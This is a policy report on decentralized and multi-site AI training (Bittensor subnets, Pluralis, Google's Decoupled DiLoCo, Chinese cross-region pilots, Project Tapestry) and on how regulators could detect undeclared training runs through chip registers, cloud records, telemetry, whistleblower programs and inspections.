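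### How token prices limit the hardware

A network that pays in tokens can support only as much hardware as those tokens will pay for. If it issues R tokens a day at a price of P dollars, and each peer costs c dollars a day to run, the number of peers that can break even is:

n = R × P / c

If a network issues 1,000 tokens a day, each worth $10, and running a peer costs $500 a day, the tokens can cover the costs of 20 peers. If the token's price fell by 63%, as Templar's did after Covenant AI left, they would cover only seven.

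Real peers would not all leave at once. Those who own chips and have no better use for them may continue at a low price, while those who rent by the hour have a strong reason to stop. But over a run of several months, the price has to stay high enough to keep expensive hardware in the network.

Bittensor links this budget closely to investors' opinions. BlockEden.xyz explains that each subnet has a pool containing TAO and the subnet's own token. Investors put TAO into the pool in exchange for subnet tokens. Subnets that attract more TAO receive a larger share of the network's new rewards. A promising model can therefore bring in money for more hardware, which may produce a better model.

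The same process can work in reverse, even for a subnet that has done nothing wrong. MyToken's *Covenant AI Leaves Bittensor and the Ecosystem Takes a Hit* lists three subnets outside Covenant AI's control whose tokens fell by 27% to 34% after the company announced its exit. An organizer can avoid this risk by supplying the hardware itself, as Pluralis largely did near the start of its May run, but the organizer's budget then limits the network's size.

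### A network that already reveals less

Subnet 3 has become harder for outsiders to follow, even though it has not grown. Templar paid peers for an update about every 20 minutes, whereas Teutonic pays for finished models. Each miner now trains privately, using any data and hardware, and then challenges the current best model, called the king.

dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes the contest. The evaluator tests both models on the same passages and subtracts the challenger's loss from the king's for each one. It then resamples these differences 10,000 times to estimate how small the average improvement could plausibly be. The challenger wins only if even this cautious estimate exceeds a set minimum, 0.0015 by default. According to TAO Daily, the king's owner receives all of the subnet's rewards until another model wins.

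Between 2 June and 10 August 2026, miners fought 2,163 of these duels and replaced the king 203 times. The best model had 8.6 billion parameters and scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with 67.1 for the much larger Covenant-72B.

Outsiders can download that model, but they can't estimate its compute because nobody counted the training tokens. Matching Covenant-72B's compute would have required about 9 trillion tokens. Ninety B200 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed could have processed them in the 70 days. One company could have owned all those chips without changing the duel results. Outsiders also can't check whether miners trained on the benchmark questions.

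Steeves brought this about without needing to hide anything. Judging finished models is simpler than checking thousands of updates and lets miners try whatever methods they like. Miners also pay for their own failed attempts, and a small contributor may never win a reward.

### Designs that would hide more

Other changes could also reduce what outsiders see while leaving a network open to strangers:

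| Change | What outsiders would stop seeing | Could strangers join and be paid? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only validators can read updates | Each peer's updates | Yes | In use for reinforcement learning |
| Trusted hardware | Updates, and possibly the parameters | Yes, with suitable chips | Secure chips exist, but specialized ones for checking training may take 6 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Updates, training data and model design | In principle | Proof of concept expected around 2029 |
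| Private payments | Who earned how much | Yes | Established for ordinary cryptocurrency payments |
| Split models | The complete parameters | Yes | Splitting is in use; tests of stronger protection reached 1 billion parameters |

**Private updates.** INTELLECT-2 has already paid strangers for work that only the organizer's systems could read. Agora also limits who handles contributors' work. Avraham and colleagues let only Pluralis's machines average the parameters within a stage, because a contributor that left during the averaging could spoil the result.

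If Templar had hidden peers' files from one another, a trusted machine would have had to do the averaging for everyone. An authority could then have stopped the run by shutting that machine down, and peers could not have checked Gauntlet's scores for themselves.

Trusted hardware can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot inspect, and produce a signed statement identifying the program. A network could use these statements to confirm that a peer ran the correct software without anyone seeing the peer's update. But many consumer graphics cards lack this feature, so requiring it could exclude the kind of contributors who supplied most of Agora's machines.

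The network would also depend on the chips' manufacturers. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang point out that only a handful of companies control this technology. They consider this a weakness for international agreements, where states may not trust one another's suppliers. It would also be a problem for a permissionless network, because a government could pressure the manufacturer.

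**Zero-knowledge proofs** show that someone performed a calculation correctly without revealing its inputs. Existing systems are much too slow for training a large model. One takes about 250 seconds to prove a single step of a limited form of fine-tuning on a 13-billion-parameter model.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking only a sample of the training steps. The trainer publishes fingerprints of the data, the starting parameters and the intermediate results. An auditor then picks steps at random, and the trainer repeats them and proves that the results match. The researchers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a $100 million run, and that a deployable proof of concept is about three years away.

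The design would be hard to use in a network of strangers. Repeated calculations must match exactly, which is difficult on mixed hardware. The strongest version also requires an auditor to install a device that records traffic between machines, and the design does not yet cover training across several data centers. If researchers solved these problems, a proof could certify a run's total compute while keeping the model and data secret. Regulators might then know the size of a run more precisely than they do now, even though the public could see less of the training.

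**Private payments.** Cryptocurrencies such as Monero and Zcash can hide who paid whom and how much. If a training network used this technology, investigators could not follow a peer's rewards to an exchange, though the network's updates and checkpoints could remain public. Token holders would find it harder to confirm that the network had paid peers according to their scores. Some exchanges also refuse to trade such currencies, which could reduce demand for the token and therefore how much hardware it can pay for.

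### Models that nobody can copy

Pluralis's split models deserve more attention than the other changes because the company sees them as a way to finance growth. Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unextractable Protocol Models* that contributors cannot recover the cost of a very large run if anyone can copy the result. If the complete model exists only inside the network, the network can charge for its use and share the income. In *A Third Path*, Pluralis proposes giving contributors partial ownership of the model.

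Splitting the model isn't enough to prevent copying. Someone could leave and rejoin under different names until they had collected every stage. Long and colleagues make this harder by repeatedly changing the parameters where two stages meet. If V is the last set of parameters in one stage and U is the first set in the next, the machines choose a random matrix M and apply it to V and its inverse to U:

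(V × M) × (M⁻¹ × U) = V × U

The changes cancel out, so the model behaves as before. The machines then delete M. With ordinary numbers, suppose one stage multiplies by 6 and the next by 5, for a total of 30. Doubling the first number and halving the second gives 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Later tripling the first and dividing the second by 3 gives 36 and about 0.83. Someone who combined the earlier 12 with the later 0.83 would get about 10 instead of 30.

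This greatly reduces the advantage of waiting. For an attacker with a share p of the machines, in a network with S stages and R copies of each, the approximate chance of collecting a usable model within t changes is:

- without the protection: (p × R × t)^S
- with the protection: (t − 2) × (3 × p × R)^S

These estimates apply while the chances are small. With seven stages, doubling the time available multiplies the first chance by 2^7 = 128 but only about doubles the second. More copies of each stage make both attacks easier, so a growing network would have to add stages or limit the number of copies.

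In tests on models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, 10,000 changes had almost no effect on the models' predictions, and the protection added 1.6% to training time. Getting mismatched pieces to work together through further training took at least 60% of the text needed to train a model from scratch. The protection has not yet been tested against a determined attacker in a large public run.

Long and colleagues say the code and data could stay open. Outsiders could test the model if the network sold access to it, but they couldn't download a checkpoint to count its parameters or study its internal workings. Buteau, a commentator on Pluralis, describes the arrangement as closer to shared ownership than to either open weights or a company's paid service.

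Such a network has also yet to run without its founder, since Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the Agora run "was not decentralized".

### Reasons to keep publishing

All of these designs could reduce the publicity that attracts hardware owners and token buyers to a network. On Bittensor, a subnet that concealed its results would have to persuade investors to buy its token without knowing what they were paying for. Teutonic has a practical reason to publish its best model, the current king, because miners need to download it to improve on it.

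Companies such as Prime Intellect also have a reason to publish because they have open-source goals. A company can change its goals, but contributors who joined because of them might leave.

These incentives give organizers more reason to keep some records public than others. Organizers can recruit people with a dashboard and impressive test scores, without publishing individual updates or the details of every payment. A large permissionless network would therefore probably remain easy to notice, even if outsiders could no longer measure its compute or reconstruct how it trained the model. The incentives would be much weaker if one wealthy customer or government paid for all the hardware, because the organizers would no longer need to attract strangers or token buyers.

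## Which public signals disappear when one operator runs everything

A company that owns or rents all its training machines can use the same low-communication methods as a permissionless network and publish nothing. It knows which machines are taking part, so it needs no public list of them. It has no strangers to recruit or reward, and it doesn't have to worry that contributors are inventing their results.

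Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google announced in April 2026, shows how much this simplifies the design. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe groups of machines that each train a copy of the model. Each group reports how many tokens it has processed since its last exchange and how many steps it took. A central program uses the report to decide how much influence the group's copy should have:

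weight = tokens × (tokens / steps)

A group that doubled its reported token count without doing extra work would quadruple its weight. In Templar, peers earn money for good scores, so some peer would surely try this. Gauntlet therefore measures the effect of an update instead of relying on the peer's report. Google can trust the reports because it runs every machine.

Most of the public record of an open network has a similar explanation:

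| Public signal | Purpose in an open network | Does a single operator have a reason to produce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' keys and registrations | Show whom to score and pay | No, a private list of machines is enough |
| Scores and reward shares | Pay peers for useful work | No |
| Token payments | Attract and keep hardware owners | No, it pays for staff, power and rented machines privately |
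| Readable update files | Let strangers check and average the work | No, updates can stay on its own network |
| Current parameters | Let newcomers join | No, it copies them between its own sites |
| Training software | Lets strangers take part | Only if it wants outside developers to use the software |
| Live dashboard | Recruits contributors and token buyers | No, its engineers can use a private one |
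| Benchmark results | Attract contributors, users and investors | Yes, if it sells or publicizes the model |
| Finished model | Serves open-source goals and advertises the network | Sometimes, for the same reasons |
| Research papers | Bring scientific credit and recruits | Often, but it can leave out details or wait |

A single operator can choose what to publish and when. Outsiders could follow Covenant-72B for months while peers were still training it, but they usually learn about a company's run only when the product or paper comes out, which is too late to influence the training. The company's run still needs chips, buildings, electricity and staff, which investigators may be able to find, but nobody has to disclose them publicly.

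### Gemini and GPT-4.5

The best-known dispersed runs produced commercial products. Google's paper on the first Gemini model disclosed that the company had used several data centers. The online notes *multicluster training* also quote Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, as saying that Google trained the model "across multiple sites, and multiple clusters within those sites". Google arranged its chips in groups of 4,096 and kept the copies of the model synchronized throughout, so it relied on fast connections instead of low-communication training. For Gemini 2.5 it used several neighboring buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*

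OpenAI confirmed that it had trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters. Its paper on power supply mentions training jobs that occupy multiple data centers on the same electricity grid, so the sites may have been fairly close together. In a May 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model between two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

Some evidence came from outside the AI developers. Transformer quotes Dylan Patel, founder of the research company SemiAnalysis, as saying that Microsoft had signed contracts worth more than $10 billion with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Patel took this as a sign that Microsoft and OpenAI had worked out how to train across several data centers. Microsoft has since advertised the network, which can carry up to 400 terabits a second.

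The public knew about Gemini and GPT-4.5 because the companies sold access to them. Outsiders could not see when and where the training took place, or check how much compute it used. Under a law based on FLOP, only the amount of compute matters, and spreading the work over several buildings does not change it.

### Google's Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, every worker waits for the others at each exchange, so one broken machine can hold up the whole run. Decoupled DiLoCo removes the wait. Each group of machines, called a learner, trains at its own pace, and a central program called the syncer combines their work:

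1. The software divides the model's parameters into 24 fragments.
2. At each step, a learner sends one fragment to the syncer and continues training. It therefore sends the whole model once every 24 steps.
3. The syncer needs a fragment from only one learner to proceed, but it waits briefly for others if there is time.
4. It combines the fragments it has, using the weights described above, and sends the result back to the learners.
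5. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies the latest state from another learner and rejoins.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested the design by simulating hardware failures. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run with 1.2 million chips will have a failure about every 26 seconds. The table shows how much of the machines' time would go to useful training:

| Simulated chips | Conventional training | Conventional training that can continue with fewer chips | Decoupled DiLoCo with 8 learners |
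|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 18% | 40% | 80% |

A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens under the 1.2-million-chip failure pattern averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image benchmarks, compared with 69.7 and 59.4 for the better conventional method. The experiments used only thousands of real chips, so nobody has shown that the system works with a million.

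Google announced the work on 23 April 2026. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In a simulation with eight data centers, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for the conventional one. The announcement also compares 88% useful training time for the new method with 27% for conventional training. The advantage is smaller against conventional training that can continue with fewer chips, which reaches 58%.

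The announcement of the 12-billion-parameter run leaves out its dates, exact locations and number of training tokens. Without the token count, readers cannot use the C ≈ 6ND formula to estimate the run's compute. The run was probably much smaller than Covenant-72B, yet outsiders know far less about it.

Decoupled DiLoCo can also use machines that are free for only part of the day. In one experiment, Douillard, Rush and colleagues started with four learners and at times raised the number to 16. This shortened training time by 38% without changing the total compute, whereas conventional training with the same extra machines shortened it by 20%. A company could therefore train a model partly on spare capacity in existing data centers, without building a new one.

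### Training across regions in China

Chinese companies and institutes have published similar work. *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) came from a software unit of the state-owned telecom company China Mobile and from Zero Gravity Labs, which develops a blockchain for AI. The goal was to train models with more than 100 billion parameters over connections of 1 gigabit per second.

Their calculation shows why ordinary DiLoCo would struggle. Suppose three clusters train a 100-billion-parameter model and store each parameter's change in 4 bytes. Each exchange would involve about 533 gigabytes:

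2 × (3 − 1) / 3 × 100 billion × 4 bytes ≈ 533 gigabytes

Sending this at 1 gigabit a second would take about 71 minutes. If the clusters trained for 500 one-second steps between exchanges, they would compute for only about 8 minutes in every 79.

DiLoCoX reduces the delay by compressing the updates and sending one round's updates during the next round of training. It also splits the model across the chips in each cluster, so no chip has to hold all of it. The machines exchanged updates every 125 steps, and DiLoCoX halved the size of the updates with a mathematical approximation and rounded the numbers in them to 4 bits. Together these measures cut communication about 1,000-fold.

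Qi and colleagues tested the system on 160 Nvidia A800 chips with a 107-billion-parameter model. It processed 3,728 tokens a second, compared with 10.4 for conventional training over the same slow connections. After 4,000 steps, the model's loss was 4.20, against 3.90 for conventional training, which corresponds to a perplexity about 35% higher. Qi and colleagues describe this drop in quality as negligible. The test was short, used a small set of Wikipedia articles and slowed the connections with software. It showed that the method runs at this size, but it did not produce a useful model or link distant sites.

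Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training* reports that China Telecom announced a pilot at real sites in Tianjin and Beijing, using a 177-billion-parameter model and 1,024 chips. Training ran at 97% to 99% of the speed it reaches in a single data center. The signals traveled through 500 kilometers of fiber, but the fiber formed a loop, so the sites were much closer together than that.

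Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) give a scholarly account of similar work by China Telecom and Huawei in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*. The work, which may involve the same installation, also used 1,024 chips, in two data centers 120 kilometers apart, and lost at most 3% of performance. They call it the first production deployment of training across data centers, which is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier account of Gemini.

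The China Telecom pilot depended on a connection of 3.2 terabits a second, at least 640 times the speed of the links Google used for its 12-billion-parameter model. The pilot therefore provides little evidence about training over ordinary internet connections.

Chinese institutions openly discuss their reasons for cross-region training. In *AI大模型跨域训练池化调度技术体系白皮书*, a white paper from Purple Mountain Laboratories, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2025) define this as several computing centers training one model. They expect models with trillions of parameters to need tens of thousands of chips or more, which would be difficult to power and support in one place.

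Chinese state media have made larger claims about a research network that links 40 cities through 55,000 kilometers of fiber. Its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state-run *Science and Technology Daily* that connected computing centers achieve 98% of a single center's efficiency, according to Gizmodo's *China Launches 34,175-Mile AI Network That Acts Like One Massive Supercomputer* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *China's new nation-spanning network eclipses 100 Gbps transferring 72 terabytes across 1,000km* notes that the claims rest on controlled demonstrations. The main one moved telescope data between two provinces at about 100 gigabits a second. Moving a large file quickly is much easier than keeping a training run going for months, and neither outlet names a large model trained on the network.

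China is also building a national computing network, and the state publicizes its growth. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS in June 2026, or about 2.2 × 10^21 operations a second. If Xinhua counts operations at 16-bit precision, that is about 7,000 times the combined maximum speed of the chips contributing to Covenant-72B in an average round.

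Those machines cannot yet work as a single system. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) describes a three-stage plan that Gao Wen, director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, outlined in July 2026. The first stage, recording available computing resources in a shared database, is about 70% complete. Over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks within companies or between cooperating ones. Moving work freely among many providers could take another decade or two.

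### Project Tapestry

Some training projects fall between a single operator and an open network. In April 2026 the AI Alliance (2026), a nonprofit coalition with more than 200 member organizations, launched Project Tapestry to let institutions in different countries train a shared model. Each partner keeps its training data on its own machines and shares only the resulting parameters.

AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026) describes two trials across four sites in India, Australia and the United States, with partners that included the Indian project BharatGen and Monash University in Australia. The project announced its first results on 1 September 2026. A site that lost its connection kept training on the latest version of the model it had. The Indian site had faster equipment, so it finished its data first and merged only a couple of updates from the Australian site.

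The partners also found that halving the number of exchanges made the result about a third worse. Reducing the frequency of exchanges did far less harm in the original DiLoCo experiments. The projects used different models, data and equipment, so it is hard to say which result would hold for a large run.

Tapestry's partners know each other, so they do not need anonymous scoring or token payments. The AI Alliance still maintains a public technical site and code repository, and it has released unfavorable findings as well as successes. Publishing helps it recruit governments, universities and computing providers for larger runs, which it hopes will reach frontier scale from summer 2027. Outsiders can identify Tapestry's partners more easily than Templar's peers, but they have less access to the partners' individual updates.

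The project describes itself as having no single authority over training, although its plans call for central technical integration. A smaller group of partners could make the same arrangements by private contract, and would have little reason to announce them if they already had enough hardware and money.

### Why announced runs cannot be used to count hidden ones

None of these operators seems to have tried to hide its training. Most public knowledge of the runs comes from the developers' papers, announcements and interviews. The cases show that dispersed training happens, but we can't tell from them how much more of it there is.

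If D is the number of runs that developers have disclosed and p is the share of all runs that they disclose, the total number is:

N = D / p

Suppose the public knows of six dispersed runs. The total is six if developers disclose every run and 60 if they disclose one in ten. Studying the six more closely would not reveal the disclosure rate. Estimating it would require independent evidence, such as an inspection that could find runs whether or not their operators had announced them.

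The runs that companies disclose may also differ from those they don't. Companies have more reason to announce a successful test than a failed one, and more reason to describe a research model than to explain how they trained their best product. Google, for example, gave the connection speeds for its 12-billion-parameter test but not the distances between Gemini 1.5's sites. A company's silence is weak evidence that it is hiding something, since it may see no benefit in telling competitors how it arranged its data centers.

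### Do open networks help hidden ones?

A secret operator could copy methods from permissionless networks. Templar's code is public, and Covenant-72B was six times larger than the model in Google's announced test over slow connections. A developer without a large research laboratory can be somewhat less uncertain that the method will work because of this open result.

Much of the underlying research came from companies. Douillard and colleagues developed DiLoCo at Google DeepMind, and Prime Intellect then published its own version. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reports a test with machines in three countries. It also reports that, with a 150-million-parameter model, DiLoCo learned more slowly at first and matched its stronger conventional competitor only at the end of 88,000 steps. Qi and colleagues used Google's method as their starting point and OpenDiLoCo as a comparison.

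Ideas also move from open projects to large companies, and Kryś and colleagues expect these companies to quickly adopt any useful innovation from decentralized training. Stopping open networks from publishing would therefore slow some developers, but Google's papers and the existing code would remain available. Independent researchers would also lose evidence about how well these methods work.

Many of the open networks' inventions, such as Gauntlet's ratings and TOPLOC's proofs, are useless to a secret operator because it controls all its machines.

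### The economic case for staying in one place

Companies that can afford large data centers usually have little reason to disperse their training. Epoch AI examined this by designing a run that would use 10 gigawatts of power at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The sites would exchange updates after every batch, without any low-communication training:

- Finishing in 100 days would leave about 4.8 seconds for each batch.
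- With extremely fast fiber connections, an exchange would take less than a quarter of a second.
- Even if the machines did no computing during exchanges, the run would take at most five extra days.
- The network would cost about $410 million, compared with $90 billion to build the data centers.

Despite the small extra cost, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer one large campus whenever they can find enough power. More sites mean more connections that can fail, more complicated software and more permits. A single campus also lets a company adopt future training methods that need faster communication. Transformer draws a similar conclusion because companies still plan giant data centers even though power is hard to find.

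Epoch AI expects power shortages to make companies spread out training runs that need more than 10 gigawatts. In the United States, requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for one huge customer that might go bankrupt.

Runs dispersed for this reason would still be conspicuous. Epoch AI's plan uses sites of 300 to 800 megawatts. Kryś and colleagues equate 100 megawatts with the electricity use of about 80,000 households, so even the smallest site would use as much as about 240,000 homes. According to Transformer, connecting the sites would also require large fiber projects, which would be easy to notice.

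Google's newer results weaken the point about fiber. Douillard reports that data centers can often get 2 to 5 gigabits a second over existing connections, without a custom network. A model much larger than 12 billion parameters would need more capacity or less frequent exchanges, so the result does not show whether existing connections would be enough for frontier training. Reinforcement learning may also make dispersal more attractive, because it requires fewer exchanges between chips than pre-training does.

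The economic case also depends on the operator wanting the cheapest and simplest run, but an operator with a reason to hide might accept a more expensive one. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) uses modeling to argue that large dispersed runs are feasible, although their extra cost is currently "economically unpalatable".

Existing laws give companies little reason to disperse a training run and keep it secret, because publishing documents and reporting incidents, as California requires, is probably much cheaper. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would create a stronger incentive, because a developer that defied its ban would have to train in secret. A government might also pay for secrecy if it feared that a rival was doing the same. The preferences of today's companies are a poor guide to what such a developer or government would do.

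## How a run that publishes nothing could be found

A developer that hides a training run still needs chips, buildings, electricity and staff, and investigators can look for evidence of each. Most of that evidence is much harder to obtain than Templar's public files, because getting it requires legal powers, help from companies or access to another country.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examine how rival states could check each other's compliance with rules on large AI projects, meaning those that use thousands of chips for several months. Inspectors would have to confirm that developers' reports about their computing are true, and also that nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips. The researchers propose six largely independent sources of evidence, which they call layers:

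| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides trust read the data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments estimate a site's total computing | Unsolved technical problems |
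| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layers that rely on people could start with little preparation, while those that rely on equipment need years of research. Taps and sensors also collect nothing from a site that inspectors don't know about. Finding a hidden run therefore depends mainly on tracking chips, money and people.

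### Tracking the chips

A chip register would record each AI chip's owner and location from manufacture to disposal. Investigators could then look for chips that no owner can account for. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers a register practical because fewer than two dozen factories were making advanced chips in 2023. Rahman thinks a register would work especially well against dispersed training, which needs more chips in total because it is less efficient than training in one place.

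The register would have to be almost complete. An H100 can perform about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second, so at 40% of that speed, about 2,900 of them could reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold in 100 days. A dispersed run would need more, but 2,900 is about 0.02% of the 15.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimated worldwide. Ordinary losses and clerical errors could easily leave more chips than that unaccounted for.

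Location checks would help keep the register accurate. A server at a known location sends a coded challenge to a chip, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light (about 300,000 kilometers a second) and t is the time for the round trip. A reply after 4 milliseconds means the chip is within 600 kilometers. Repeating the test from other servers narrows the area but doesn't give a street address.

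*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the policy institute IAPS, finds that software alone could verify chips' locations fairly cheaply. Ansari reports an estimate of under $1 million over several years, with a few dozen servers. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, is more cautious. It calls the cost feasible but "non-trivial" and says the method's shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends physical inspections to follow up on leads from the checks.

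Somebody would have to do that work, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that enforces chip export controls, as extremely constrained. Many older chips also lack the software needed for location checks, and Rahman expects this gap to last until those chips wear out. Even a perfect check shows only where a chip is, so a chip at its registered location could still be taking part in an undeclared run.

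### Purchases, payments and power

Purchase records might reveal a buyer that has acquired far more hardware than its declared work requires. Investigators could compare invoices and customs declarations with leases, electricity bills and payrolls. Ansari cites research that used existing trade data to identify intermediaries evading export controls on chips.

Auditing hardware purchases works better for finding large runs. In Rahman's model of dispersed training, the hardware costs about $3.8 billion for a run at California's threshold, $31 million at the EU's systemic-risk threshold and $1.6 million at the proposed treaty's limit. A private company would struggle to conceal billions of dollars of purchases from auditors, but $1.6 million is an ordinary equipment budget for many businesses and universities. Purchase records also don't show what the buyer did with the chips, so an auditor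 would need a reason to look more closely.

Ansari considers power monitoring ready for detecting large computing sites. However, power use alone cannot show whether a site is training AI or, for example, running a climate simulation, and nobody has published the method's false alarm rate. Rahman expects that neither electricity records nor heat images would reveal sufficiently small sites.

### People who know about the run

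A data center needs a fairly small team, whereas a dispersed run needs people to buy, install and repair machines in many places. Each of them might tell somebody. If n people know enough to report the run and each has an independent chance q of doing so, the chance that at least one reports it is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the run, the chance of exposure would be 18% with 20 people and over 99% with 500. The true figures would be lower, because colleagues influence one another and a technician who repairs servers may not know what they compute. But adding sites still increases the risk, because it brings in more staff, suppliers, landlords and deliveries.

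A reward program is meant to increase q. Rahman uses as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program for financial violations, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. A similar program for AI would need no new hardware and could cover chips already in use. But it would need a law that bans the training, or at least requires the developer to declare it, since otherwise there would be no violation to report.

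Rahman also proposes adding a memory limit to the treaty, which would force a secret developer to use more sites. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities covers only computing speed. The memory limit would be 1,280 gigabytes, the amount that 16 H100s contain. Rahman estimates that a developer that stayed under both limits would need about five times as many sites to produce an equally good model, and that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50% more.

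### Visiting the sites

An inspection is the most direct way to confirm a suspicion, because inspectors can count chips, examine records and question staff. Ansari rates inspections as technically ready. Nuclear arms control provides a precedent, since a treaty that took effect in 2011 allowed the United States and Russia to inspect each other's sites up to 18 times a year.

Inspections take a lot of labor, and inspectors need to know where to go. Finding one site of a dispersed run could lead them to others through its network connections, suppliers and employees. Rahman advises visiting all the suspected sites in a coordinated operation, because a system like Google's Decoupled DiLoCo keeps training when it loses some machines.

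*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes a US bill for mentioning only "periodic" audits and argues that inspectors should arrive at random or with very little warning. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but nuclear inspectors work on the same principle. Refusing entry would also be informative. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat a refusal as a violation in itself, even though it would not prove that a secret run exists.

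### Combining cloud companies' records

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the cloud company. According to Ansari, cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. They do this for billing and to detect fraud, and they don't need to read the customer's data or code to do it.

The records are more useful when someone can add them up. H100 chips running at 40% of their maximum speed would need about 7 million chip-hours to reach the EU's systemic-risk threshold. If a customer spread that evenly over five companies, each would see only 1.4 million, and none could tell from its own records that the total was above the threshold. Ansari describes a proposal for each company to track its customers' accumulated chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal limit. A regulator or a shared database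 would have to combine the counts for a run spread across several companies.

This method requires cloud companies to identify their customers reliably, including the owners behind any company that rents chips. Executive Order 14110 would have made US cloud companies identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, but the plan ended when the order was revoked. Companies in other countries might not take part, and competitors may object to sharing customer information. The method also doesn't cover chips that a developer owns and keeps on its own premises.

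### Recognizing training from a chip's activity

Billing records show that a customer used thousands of chips, but not whether the chips were training a model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether readings that Nvidia chips already produce could be used to detect training. The study's software recorded nine values every second, including power use, temperature, memory use and the amount of data moving in and out. None of these values reveals the model or its training text.

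The method relies on the fact that training uses about three times as much energy per token as running a finished model, because training also has to calculate changes to the parameters.

The researchers collected readings from 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop graphics processor to the B200. Of these, 867 trained a model, 352 used a finished one, and 185 did something else, such as scientific simulation or cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs. They then used the readings to build a random forest, a program that combines the votes of many simple decision trees. Over five rounds, they invented new disguises and retrained the program to recognize them.

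| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| All samples, normally 30 seconds each | 98.2% classified correctly |
| Training samples | 98.9% recognized |
| Samples of other work | 3.1% wrongly flagged as training |
| Types of disguise that the program had not seen | 95.2% classified correctly on average |
| Disguised training on several chips at once | At least 99.6% recognized |
| New disguises by someone who had studied an earlier version of the program | 43% to 87% recognized |

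A false-alarm rate of 3.1% could overwhelm investigators. Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 chips that are training models and 100,000 that are doing other work. In one round of checks, the program would correctly flag about 989 chips and wrongly flag about 3,060, so only about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training models. Watching each chip for longer should help, although errors on the same job may repeat. The company could also require stronger evidence before flagging a chip, but it would then miss more training.

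Training is legal in most cases. The program does not show how large the whole run is or which other sites belong to it, so investigators would have to combine its results with chip-hours and customer records. Low-communication methods should not make the training itself much harder to recognize, since each site trains normally between exchanges. But the experiments used machines with at most eight chips, and a real cluster may have thousands.

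The results also assume the readings are genuine. A cloud company controls the machines it rents out, so it can collect readings that customers cannot alter. When the suspected developer owns the machines, Rahman and Tajdari's method needs hardware that protects the readings, a secure way to send them to the inspector, and a guarantee that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Even then, inspectors have to know the chips exist. The study is therefore most useful for rented chips and declared data centers, and least useful for privately owned chips at unknown sites.

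### Companies and states

Rahman rates several countermeasures separately for private operators and states, assuming that governments have put them into practice:

| Countermeasure | Against non-state operators | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programs | High | Low | Very low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
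| Registration based on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Internet traffic monitoring | Very low | Very low | Medium |

These ratings are Rahman's judgments, not measurements. Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which drafted the treaty that many of these measures would support. The rating for internet limits is hard to reconcile with the paper's text, where Rahman calls them likely ineffective. Rahman recommends neither those limits nor traffic monitoring. Most internet traffic is encrypted, and low-communication training can generate so little traffic that a site's usage looks much like that of an ordinary household or office.

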